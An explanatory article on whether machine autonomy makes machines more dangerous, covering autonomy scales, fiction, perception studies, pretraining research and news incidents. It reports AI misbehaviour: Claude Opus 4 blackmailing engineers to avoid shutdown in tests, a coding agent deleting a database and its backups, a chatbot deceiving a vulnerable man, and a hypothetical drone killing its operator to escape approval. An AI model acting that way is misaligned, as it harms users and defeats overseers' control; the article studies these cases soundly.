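# Does machine autonomy by itself increase the risk of violence toward humans?

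## What is being claimed when autonomous machines are called dangerous?

Machine autonomy is the extent to which a machine chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving each one. Driverless cars, some weapons, some robots and AI agents (AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or moving a robot arm) all have it to some degree. Many people assume that a machine becomes more dangerous to humans as its autonomy grows, and some researchers agree. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), for example, argues that risks to people rise as users give up more control. This assumption combines several different claims, and evidence for one can fail to support another. Most of its key words, including "autonomous", are also ambiguous.

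### Autonomy and what people confuse with it

Automation is closely related to autonomy but distinct from it. A thermostat can switch a boiler on and off for years without anyone's approval, but it makes no choices because its manufacturer set the rule in advance. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 review, quotes a textbook test from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives and learns itself. By this test, a thermostat has almost no autonomy. Automated machines can still injure people, as when a factory press on a timer closes on someone's hand.

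Capability is what a machine is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it to do so unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes capability from autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper's example of a weak agent with a lot of autonomy is a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

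Danger also depends on the means of harm, which are the force, speed, weapons or access through which a machine could injure someone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a related idea, efficacy, meaning a system's power to affect its surroundings. Efficacy depends on how much control the system has over its surroundings and on whether they are simulated, reached only through people, or physical. The paper scores efficacy and autonomy separately, each from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools, both get 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy and Claude gets 3. ChatGPT-3.5 scores lower than AlphaGo on autonomy but higher on efficacy, because people act on what it writes. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 on both. These scores are judgement calls, and the two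 language models are long out of date, but it seems hard to dispute that a system can act autonomously without having the means to injure anyone, as AlphaGo does when it plays Go unattended.

Four familiar machines show how far these properties come apart.

| Machine | Autonomy | Capability | Means of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost none: a preset rule | One switch | Slight, through the heating |
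| Remotely operated surgical robot | Almost none: a surgeon guides the movements | Very fine movement, for surgery only | Instruments inside a living body |
| Driverless car | High, on the roads it serves | Driving and little else | Mass and speed among people |
| Coding agent | Whatever its developer and user allow | Broad, wherever software reaches | No body, but access to files, accounts and perhaps equipment |

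Of the four, the surgical robot has the closest physical contact with the person it could injure, but it has hardly any autonomy. The coding agent is the most useful for testing the assumption because its operators can change its autonomy without changing anything else.

None of this requires consciousness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a robot could cross a room and carry out complex tasks there without having humanlike beliefs. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that one influential account of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) also leaves out consciousness, because its only criterion is performance.

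Philosophers often use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean self-rule, the capacity to examine one's own desires, reject some of them and live by a policy of one's own. Someone who notices that they eat when anxious and resolves to stop is exercising this capacity. A driverless car chooses its lane and speed, but the passenger chooses the destination, and the car cannot come to disapprove of driving. The shared word makes it easy to assume that a machine might turn against its makers, as a self-ruling being might, when the machine is autonomous only in the engineer's sense that it acts without anyone checking the action first.

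### Two scales of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues grade AI agents by how much the AI model controls the steps a program takes. Their five levels, adapted from earlier work, range from a model that only returns text to one that writes and runs its own code.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The whole course of the program |
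| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which prepared function to run, and with what inputs | Which functions are on offer |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, after the initial request |

Feng and colleagues focus instead on the user's role. They describe five ways of running a single agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). A user acting as an operator plans and does the research, while the agent supplies search terms, summaries and bits of code on demand. A collaborator drafts a plan and divides the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any moment. With a consultant, the agent plans and executes the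 work, pausing to ask for the user's preferences or expertise. The consultant can request changes but may be unable to take over. An approver deals with the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

In mid-2025 Feng and colleagues placed two coding agents, Replit's agent and GitHub's Copilot Agent, at the consultant level of this scale, and Devin, a more independent coding agent, at the approver level. The top two roles roughly match the distinction between human approval and human supervision, which matters a good deal for safety. Under human approval, a person must agree to an action before the machine takes it. Under human supervision, a person watches and can step in, but does not approve each action.

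The same machine can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A coding agent that writes its own programs but needs the user to click before it runs each one would be near the top of the scale that Mitchell and colleagues propose, which is based on what the software decides, but near the bottom of the other, which is based on what the user does. The user's role is probably the better guide to danger, because it shows whether anyone had a chance to block an action.

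Feng and colleagues conclude from their scale that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. This seems right, though their proposed test for autonomy partly undercuts it. An evaluator would run the agent on a task without help, add user involvement until the agent succeeds, and set its autonomy level by how much help it needed. An incompetent agent would therefore score as less autonomous, even if its developer had left it running unattended.

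### Violence, accident, negligence and misuse

The usual definition of violence in public health comes from the World Health Organization's 2002 *World report on violence and health*. By this definition, people commit violence when they deliberately use "physical force or power", or threaten to, against themselves, someone else or a group. The act must also cause, or be very likely to cause, injury, death, psychological harm, deprivation or stunted development.

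Dahlberg and Krug explain in *Violence a global public health problem*, a version of that report's introduction, that violence requires intent to commit the act, but not intent to cause the resulting harm. A parent who shakes a crying infant to quieten it has used violence, even if the parent never meant to cause brain damage. Most road crashes and burns fall outside the definition because they are unintentional. The word "power" extends the definition to threats, intimidation and neglect.

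Injury is therefore a much broader category than violence. WHO's *Injuries and violence* (2024) puts deaths from injury at 4.4 million a year, of which 3.16 million are unintentional and 1.25 million violent. Its proportions imply that more than half of the violent deaths are suicides. A machine could cause many more deaths from injury without causing any violent ones.

For machines, the relevant part of the definition is the intentional use of force against other people. An accident is harm that nobody intended. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, as when a factory removes the fence around a robot arm to save time. The resulting injuries are still accidents in the sense that nobody meant to use force. (The WHO uses "neglect" to mean something closer to withholding care from a person in one's power.) In misuse, a person intentionally uses a machine to cause harm, and the violence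 is that person's whether they use a hammer or a drone.

Whether a machine can be violent depends on what counts as an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether software can have one. A workable test is whether force against a person was part of the machine's plan, as a goal or as a means to one, rather than a by-product. By this test, a robot arm that hits a worker its sensors missed has caused an accident, while one that hits a worker because the worker was about to switch it off has committed violence, whether or not software can have intentions.

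### Three readings of the claim

The most dramatic reading is that autonomy creates hostile aims, so that a machine left to itself will come to want people harmed, or at least out of the way. This is the only reading directly about violence. Evidence for it would be a machine that planned to use force against people without being trained or instructed to, and that stopped doing so when its autonomy was removed.

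Harm alone would not show that an autonomous machine is hostile. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reran security incidents involving AI agents and found that the agent typically took the harmful step to carry out the user's task, without recognising the hazard. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) investigates a related failure, in which an agent keeps its legitimate objective but loses the limits on how it may pursue it, for example because software has condensed its earlier instructions and dropped the prohibitions. Either failure could cause serious damage.

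A more modest reading is that autonomy raises expected harm when all else is held fixed. Testing this requires changing only the human's role while keeping the machine, tools, task and surroundings the same. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* shows the sort of rigour needed, counting something as a cause only if changing that one thing lowers the harm. The researchers cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, first with the context unchanged and then under single edits. They also set aside the agents' own explanations, because agents misreport why they acted. They found that whether an incident recurs depends mostly on the environment and task, and less on the model, so comparing machines that work in different settings could mislead.

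Many comparisons that seem to isolate the effect of autonomy also change other things. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measured how often the same models complied with harmful requests with and without a harness, the surrounding software that turns a model into an agent. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct harmful requests on its own, 20% inside one harness and 72% inside another. Other combinations of model and harness showed no real change or a decrease. The increase for GPT-5.2 matters for misuse, but it can't be attributed to autonomy alone because a harness adds tools and instructions along with any new freedom to act.

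The remaining reading is that more autonomous machines have been more harmful in practice, for whatever reason. Injury and incident records can help test this claim only if they include a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or hours worked. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents and classed 453 as low autonomy and 242 as high. They draw no inference from the difference, because the number of uses behind each figure is unknown and journalists report some failures far more readily than others.

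All 12 failure types in the comparison occur at both low and high autonomy, and some low-autonomy failures are grave. A chatbot persuaded a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man that it was a real person and gave him an address, and he died trying to get there. With more autonomy, people have fewer chances to see, stop or undo what is happening. One coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. However, the high-autonomy group includes cases where a person still approved the agent's proposals, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing that approval.

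A bad track record for autonomous machines would not show that autonomy increases risk when all else is held fixed. Driverless cars are more autonomous than thermostats, but they are also much heavier. Track records could also understate the risk from autonomy if people mostly grant it where mistakes do little harm.

### Expected harm

The all-else-fixed reading is easier to examine with a simple formula:

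expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action is dangerous × chance that nobody stops it × severity

The number of actions is how many times the machine acts over the period. Autonomy tends to increase it, since a machine that doesn't wait for permission can work faster and through the night.

The chance that an action is dangerous depends on the machine's competence, its objective and its surroundings. Autonomy need not change that chance, and could lower it if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person who previously controlled it. A fair comparison therefore includes the harm people cause when they do the same work.

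The chance that nobody stops an action applies only to dangerous actions, so an approver who catches every harmless oddity but approves the lethal actions does not reduce that chance. Removing human approval has its most direct effect here, but fences, speed limiters and automatic checks can also block an action.

Severity is the average harm done by the dangerous actions that are not stopped. It depends mainly on the means of harm and on whether anyone can reverse the damage. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that manage computer networks, states as a rule that autonomy raises the severity of failures. It argues that faults become more serious once an agent may execute changes instead of only reading data, and that approval gates nobody can bypass make those faults less likely to reach the network. In the terms used here, permission to execute is partly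 a new means of harm, so some of the extra severity comes from access, not autonomy itself.

Because the factors multiply, there is no harm if any one of them is zero, and a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. The formula covers both accidents and violence. Hostile aims would make the factors harder to treat separately, because a machine that meant to hurt people would have reason to choose dangerous actions and to take them when nobody could intervene.

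## Why do people expect independent machines to be violent?

People believed that autonomy would make machines hostile long before autonomous machines existed. Writers and film-makers have told stories based on this belief for two centuries, and experiments suggest that people feel more threatened by robots they believe to be autonomous. But the stories almost always give the machine a reason for hostility other than autonomy, and the evidence that they cause the fear is weaker than one might expect. More recently, people have worried that AI systems might learn bad behaviour from these stories, which are included in the text they are trained on.

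### The motives in the stories

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and abandons it the same night. The creature is gentle at first, but the people it approaches drive it away, and it turns to murder in revenge. After Frankenstein breaks a promise to make it a companion, it kills his friend and his bride. The creature would have been just as independent if Frankenstein had cared for it, and by its own account it would have been harmless.

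The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921. Loh and Loh's *Robots and Their Tasks in Society* traces the word to the Czech *robota*, meaning hard or forced labour, and argues that the picture of the robot as an artificial slave later guided robotics itself. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers, governments arm them as soldiers, and a scientist alters some of them to be more like people. The robots then kill every human but one. Their leader wants to have no master and to be master over others, so the killing is a slave revolt, which depends on the robots objecting to being slaves.

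Both works are about autonomy in the philosophical sense of self-rule, since the creature and the robots consider the lives their makers gave them and reject those lives.

The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) comes closer to real engineering. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, works perfectly with the crew until they decide to deactivate it. *Who's afraid of robots* recounts that HAL then tries to kill them all so it can continue the mission in its own way. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name gives a more specific cause. HAL's instructions require it both to report accurately and to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL can act on its decision because it controls the doors and life support.

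In *The Terminator* (1984), the military computer network Skynet comes to regard all humans as a threat and starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that its operators had tried to switch it off. Skynet therefore attacks to preserve itself, and it can do so because people connected it to a nuclear arsenal. The Terminator, the robot assassin that Skynet sends back in time, is highly autonomous in the engineer's sense, since it finds its target without supervision, but it is also completely obedient. In the sequel, human rebels reprogram a Terminator of the same model to protect a boy, which changes its objective but not its body, skills or independence.

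Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, was tired of plots in which robots revolt and thought they assumed bad engineering. He argued that people who make knives put handles on them, and people who made robots would build in safeguards too. His were the Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human, then require it to obey, then require it to protect itself, in that order of priority. His robots still cause trouble, but usually because of how the laws and orders interact. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury endangers two men by circling a pool of selenium they urgently need instead of fetching it. They gave the order too casually, and the robot's makers had strengthened its self-protection, so neither law overrides the other.

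Fiction also has plenty of friendly machines. Robbie, in Asimov's first robot story, is a devoted nursemaid. R2-D2 in *Star Wars* constantly acts on its own initiative, which helps its friends. WALL-E, in the 2008 film, has worked alone on an abandoned Earth for centuries and is probably the most autonomous of the three. The film's villain, by contrast, is an autopilot that fights the ship's captain because it is still following an old order.

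*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) suggests why revolt is the story people remember. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for the paper, and sorted what they found into four hopes and four matching fears. They pair the fear of an uprising with the hope that AI will give people power over others. *R.U.R.* and Skynet fit this pairing well. People build a servant or a weapon strong enough to dominate their rivals, and then have to wonder what would happen if it stopped obeying.

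### How people react to "autonomous" robots

*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) tested whether perceived autonomy makes robots less welcome. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. Some saw the robots presented as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, while others saw them presented as able only to follow commands. The first group considered robots in general significantly more threatening to human jobs, resources and safety, and to people's sense of being distinctively human. They also held more negative attitudes toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

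The experiment's description of the robots combines independence with disobedience, so it may have measured reactions to disobedience at least as much as reactions to autonomy. A warehouse robot could plan its own routes and still stop when someone pressed a button. There is good reason to worry about a robot that can ignore the button, even if it needs permission for everything else it does. Separating the two effects would take four groups of viewers, one for each combination of supervised or unsupervised and obedient or disobedient. The experiment's measure of threat also combines safety with jobs and resources, so a viewer could score as feeling threatened without expecting any violence.

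In two of the three experiments in *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) avoided the first problem by changing little more than a label. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents in which someone was injured. In one, a machine was moving a metal rod along a production line when the rod impaled a car worker in the shoulder. Each account had two versions, one about an "autonomous robot" and one about a "machine". Every participant read four accounts of each type, then rated the machine's agency (its capacity for things like self-control and planning) and how far it was to blame, both from 1 to 7.

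In the first experiment, with 145 people, the robot label raised perceived agency by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29. In the second, with 143 people, the increases were 0.30 and 0.35. The effects were small but consistent. Differences in perceived agency accounted for roughly half of the extra blame, which suggests that people hear "autonomous" and infer something like a mind. This explanation is less secure than the other findings because Dawtry and Callan did not test whether people first blame a robot and then credit it with more agency.

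Participants in the second experiment also rated whether the machine could feel anything, and the ratings were close to the bottom of the scale for both robots and machines. If that result is typical, people who blame a robot seem to picture something closer to HAL, which plans and chooses but does not obviously suffer, than to Frankenstein's lonely creature or Čapek's resentful slaves.

In the third experiment, 282 participants read that an armed humanoid robot fired its machine gun during a raid on a terrorist's compound, in unclear circumstances, and that a teenage girl later died of her wounds. Half of them had first read a description of a more sophisticated robot, and half a description of a less sophisticated one. Participants blamed the more sophisticated robot more for the same death, 3.53 against 2.95 on the seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. However, the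 two descriptions differed in the robot's sensors, navigation and ability to recognise people as well as in the amount of human oversight, so capability and autonomy increased together.

Even the sophisticated robot scored below the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average leaned toward denying that it was to blame. They gave the commanding officer about 5.0 and the operator between 4.7 and 4.9, whichever robot they had read about. People seem willing to blame a robot without blaming the humans involved any less.

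Other studies suggest that blame depends on perceived minds and broken norms. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* (2024) reports a study by Minjoo Joo of Sookmyung Women's University, in which participants blamed AI systems more for real moral violations when they thought the systems had more humanlike minds. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham compared machines with people in driving, medical and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine. This is compatible with Dawtry and Callan's results, since they compared robots with other machines, not with people.

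These blame studies all concern harm that has already happened. Someone can hold a robot responsible for an accident without expecting robots to attack anyone, so the studies are only indirect evidence about the fear of violence.

### Does science fiction cause the fear?

People may fear independent machines because of science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Two political scientists, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, tested this in a 2018 study of attitudes to autonomous weapons, which they summarised for the politics site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular science fiction films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed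 people's views.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they answered the film questions first. The films may have increased their opposition, or people who already worried about technology may have sought out films about it. Existing worry is a weaker explanation for the effect of the reminder, because the experiment varied the order of the questions, but that effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers.

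Carpenter argues elsewhere that people fear killer robots because such weapons are frightening, whatever they are called, and that campaigners are drawing on a concern that already exists. The survey partly supports this. When asked for their reasons in their own words, respondents mostly gave philosophical, moral and tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill, and few mentioned science fiction. But a few questions about films can't measure the effect of growing up with them. Nearly every American adult knows what a Terminator is, so there is no unexposed group for comparison, and people don't always know where their intuitions come from.

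Fiction may affect how people describe events more than it affects whether they are afraid. A press summary of Dawtry and Callan's research was headlined *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths*, although two of the three experiments covered accidents in many settings, including factories and healthcare. Reporters have also described some real incidents as machine revolts.

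Fiction can get the details wrong and still convey a sound worry. HAL is dangerous because its designers gave it conflicting instructions, put it in charge of life support and left the crew no safe way to switch it off. An engineer could take these design faults seriously without believing that computers resent people. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy use no violence. They quietly sideline the people who oppose them, for humanity's own good, and nobody can overrule them any longer. Such stories support a worry about losing control, which is more general than a fear of attack and arguably easier to defend. They can't establish whether a real machine would have reason to resist its operators, because that depends on the machine's goals.

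### Can hostile stories make AI systems behave worse?

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. That text includes science fiction, news and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or escape control. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that a model trained to predict such text becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. If so, fiction would be one of the causes of the behaviour it depicts. Turner told the publication Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect is still "pretty hypothetical", though the mechanism is probably real.

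Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. They added millions of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the text. Each model then chose between two options in thousands of scenarios, only some of which matched the invented documents. One option was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers would want, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option before post-training.

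| Pretraining text | Scenarios that matched the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about hostile AI to the training text had a modest effect, and none on scenarios that did not match the documents. Adding documents about friendly AI had a very large effect. Removing text about AI also helped, which is the best evidence here that ordinary web text does some damage. But the filter removed news and research as well as fiction, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from stories.

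After post-training, the model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when they added these documents only near the end of pretraining, the worse behaviour persisted after post-training. Their models were also far too small to act as agents, so the test measured only which written option a model picked. The misaligned options were things like deception and gaining resources, which are not violence.

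OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether the effect holds in a more capable model, using documents from the same collection and a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers added the documents between pretraining and reasoning training, and left out safety training so that it would not mask the result. On the two-option scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did about as well on most tests as the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI, and both matched or beat a model trained on neither. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect from this kind of text added at this stage of training.

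The stage of training at which a model reads a text may affect how much the text influences its behavior. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short first-person comments expressing good values into about a tenth of the documents their models read. Models that saw the comments from the start of pretraining made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, while models that saw them only at the end did not improve. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in a larger one. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit from late additions, and there seems to be no settled explanation for the disagreement. Because Minder and colleagues added good values instead of hostile stories, their result is only weak evidence about how much harm fiction does.

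Anthropic's research suggests that fiction may have influenced the behaviour of a real AI model. In fictional test scenarios, its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown in up to 96% of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in stories, "most likely" from science fiction. They found that a related model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Anthropic's public version of the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that combining such stories with documents about the company's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate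 from 65% to 19%.

This is suggestive, but knowing that a remedy works doesn't tell us what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues got an even larger improvement from a small set of conversations in which Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, with no stories about AI. They also attributed the failure largely to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, while the test let the model act using tools. The news coverage was less careful. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) names science fiction in its headline, but quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", a much broader category.

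AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) argues that post-training matters much more than background reading. The group has a stake in the question because it publishes scenarios about AI going wrong, and critics had accused it of helping to bring them about. It cites an experiment in which a version of Claude cheated more at tasks after reading fake documents about Claude cheating, until fairly simple post-training almost removed the tendency. It also notes that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be and not like a film robot. Anthropic's later results are consistent with this, since every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has avoided blackmail entirely in the same tests. The argument is weaker for situations that post-training does not cover, which is where Kutasov and colleagues think the problem arose.

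If stories do affect AI systems, those about helpful characters who turn harmful may matter more than those about evil robots. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about ordinary people, 100 of which featured a helpful character who gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. In further experiments, the assistant picked up habits more readily from characters that resembled it, so helpful characters influenced it more than dismissive ones. This suggests that an openly hostile Terminator should have relatively little influence on a polite assistant. HAL, which is courteous and useful until someone threatens to switch it off, could have more, and so could a novel about a loyal human employee who takes revenge on the boss.

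## What happened in the cases reported as machines turning on people?

Five well-known news stories resemble the machine revolts of fiction, but none provides good evidence that a machine developed its own aim of hurting people or getting away from them. The stories are about a factory robot that killed a worker, a humanoid that attacked engineers, a military drone that killed its operator, another drone that hunted soldiers in Libya, and a delivery robot that fled after a bus crash. The killing of the drone operator never happened. Autonomy did play a part in the bus crash, though a less dramatic one than the headlines suggested.

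### The Volkswagen factory robot

At the end of June 2015, an industrial robot killed a 22-year-old contractor at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany. He was on a team setting up the robot when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate, according to DW's *Volkswagen* (2015). Cosmos' *Man dies in robot accident at Volkswagen. Who is responsible?* (2015) notes that media reports described him as "killed by a robot". This is literally true, but it makes a fixed piece of machinery sound as if it were to blame.

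Operators could program the robot for various assembly tasks, and it normally grabbed and moved car parts in a confined area (Carrier Management, 2015). A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, places the man who died inside the safety cage that normally keeps people away from such machines. The robot probably made a movement meant for a car part while he was in the way. It was dangerous because it was strong and he was within its reach. Carrying out a programmed movement is automation, and nothing in the reports suggests that the robot chose what to do, so autonomy seems to have contributed nothing to the death.

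Volkswagen first attributed the death to human error. But *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, says it is unclear whether a human error or an engineering error caused it.

### The thrashing humanoids

In early May 2025 a video spread online of an H1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, flailing its arms and legs while two men stood next to it. An article by Ngo (2025) described the incident as an attack in its headline, *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* The robot was hanging from a frame, a common way to keep a humanoid from falling over while its movements are tested. The men dodged, one of them switched the robot off, and nobody was hurt, according to Heise's *Malfunction*.

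The most popular explanation is that the robot was reacting as if it were falling. A humanoid stays upright by measuring its tilt and moving its limbs to correct it, many times a second. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that a tether attached to the H1's head may have made its software register a fall. The software would then have triggered large corrective movements. Because the robot was hanging from a frame, those movements could not have restored its balance, so the software would have kept triggering more. New Atlas also says the men may have run a program that misfired. Unitree had confirmed neither explanation when the article appeared.

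A second H1 behaved much the same way in July 2025, and people often confuse the two videos. This robot belonged to REK, a robot-fighting company, and it thrashed until the crane holding it fell, narrowly missing the technicians. REK's Cix Liv posted that it had "completely lost his mind". He later said this happened because the team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). A policy here is the program that turns sensor readings into joint movements, and this one presumably needed a floor to push against. Nobody has independently verified the clip, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. If Liv's explanation is right, it makes the balance theory of the first video more plausible.

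Both robots moved without anyone approving each movement, so they acted autonomously in a limited sense. But they had not chosen a task or a target, and no person could approve corrections that come many times a second. REK's main project is to let people pilot fighting robots through virtual-reality headsets. A piloted humanoid would still need software to keep its balance, so the same fault could occur with a human in charge. The danger came mostly from the H1's 47 kg weight and powerful joints, and from people standing close to it in both videos.

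### The Air Force drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference in London. Most listeners understood him to be describing a drone that the Air Force was "training in simulation". The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the account published by the host, the Royal Aeronautical Society. In that account, the drone's task was to find and destroy missile sites, but a person had the final say. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After further training penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

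The story reached a large audience through Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. Even in the original version nobody died, because the operator was simulated too. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no further details of the thought experiment or its origin. Full Fact could not rule out every simulation the Air Force might have run, but there is no evidence for this one, because Hamilton was its only source and has withdrawn the claim.

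The event didn't occur, so autonomy could not have contributed to it. The scenario is mainly about a misspecified objective, a goal or reward that fails to capture what the designers wanted. The drone supposedly needed human approval to strike, yet it struck the person who had refused approval. The War Zone asked whether the imagined system could rewrite its own limits, and why its designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. If the approval step had physically controlled the weapon, the drone could not have fired.

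Hamilton still maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right that a badly chosen reward could make an operator an obstacle. But a thought experiment can only show what follows from its assumptions, and this one assumes that the drone understands what its operator and the tower do, and that its weapon works without permission.

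### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition, a small drone that can search for a target before attacking it. Syriac Press' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (2021) reported that, according to United Nations experts, Turkey had probably used it as an autonomous weapon against human targets for the first time, although the experts' own words are less definite.

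A United Nations (2021) report by the Panel of Experts on Libya describes fighting in 2020, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli pushed back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel says that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" pursued Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops and attacked them from a distance, and it gives the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous system. The "or" leaves it unclear which weapon attacked whom. The panel adds that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This describes how someone had set up the weapons, but doesn't establish that a particular Kargu-2 found and attacked a person while out of contact.

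The passage also does not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but the phrase refers to losses of Pantsir air-defence systems. Weapons used against retreating soldiers may well have killed some of them, but it would be wrong to cite the panel as saying either that nobody died or that an autonomous weapon had killed someone for the first time. The panel states more firmly that Turkey sent the Kargu-2 to Libya in violation of an arms embargo.

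If a Kargu-2 did choose its own target, its autonomy removed an important chance for a person to call off that attack. But it still would not have turned on anyone, because people deliberately launched these weapons against enemy forces and were responsible for any violence.

### The Tallinn delivery robot

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said "up to nine" people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The injuries were apparently not severe. ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* reports that the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance and nobody said yes, though one passenger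 later complained about their health.

The robot became famous for supposedly fleeing the scene. Andrei Novikov, a board member of the transport company, told Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, that it had "fled, if you can put it that way". Starship Technologies, which makes the robots, disputes this. Its head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, told ERR that the robot contacted the company's back office, whose staff were responsible for moving it off the road to a safe place. It then waited at the kerb for about ten minutes. The bus had also left, after its driver phoned the control centre, and no police or rescue vehicles had come.

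Aaviksoo blamed the crossing itself on a misread signal. El Cronista reported that it was dark, a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. Aaviksoo also said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly, and that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced its decision to cross.

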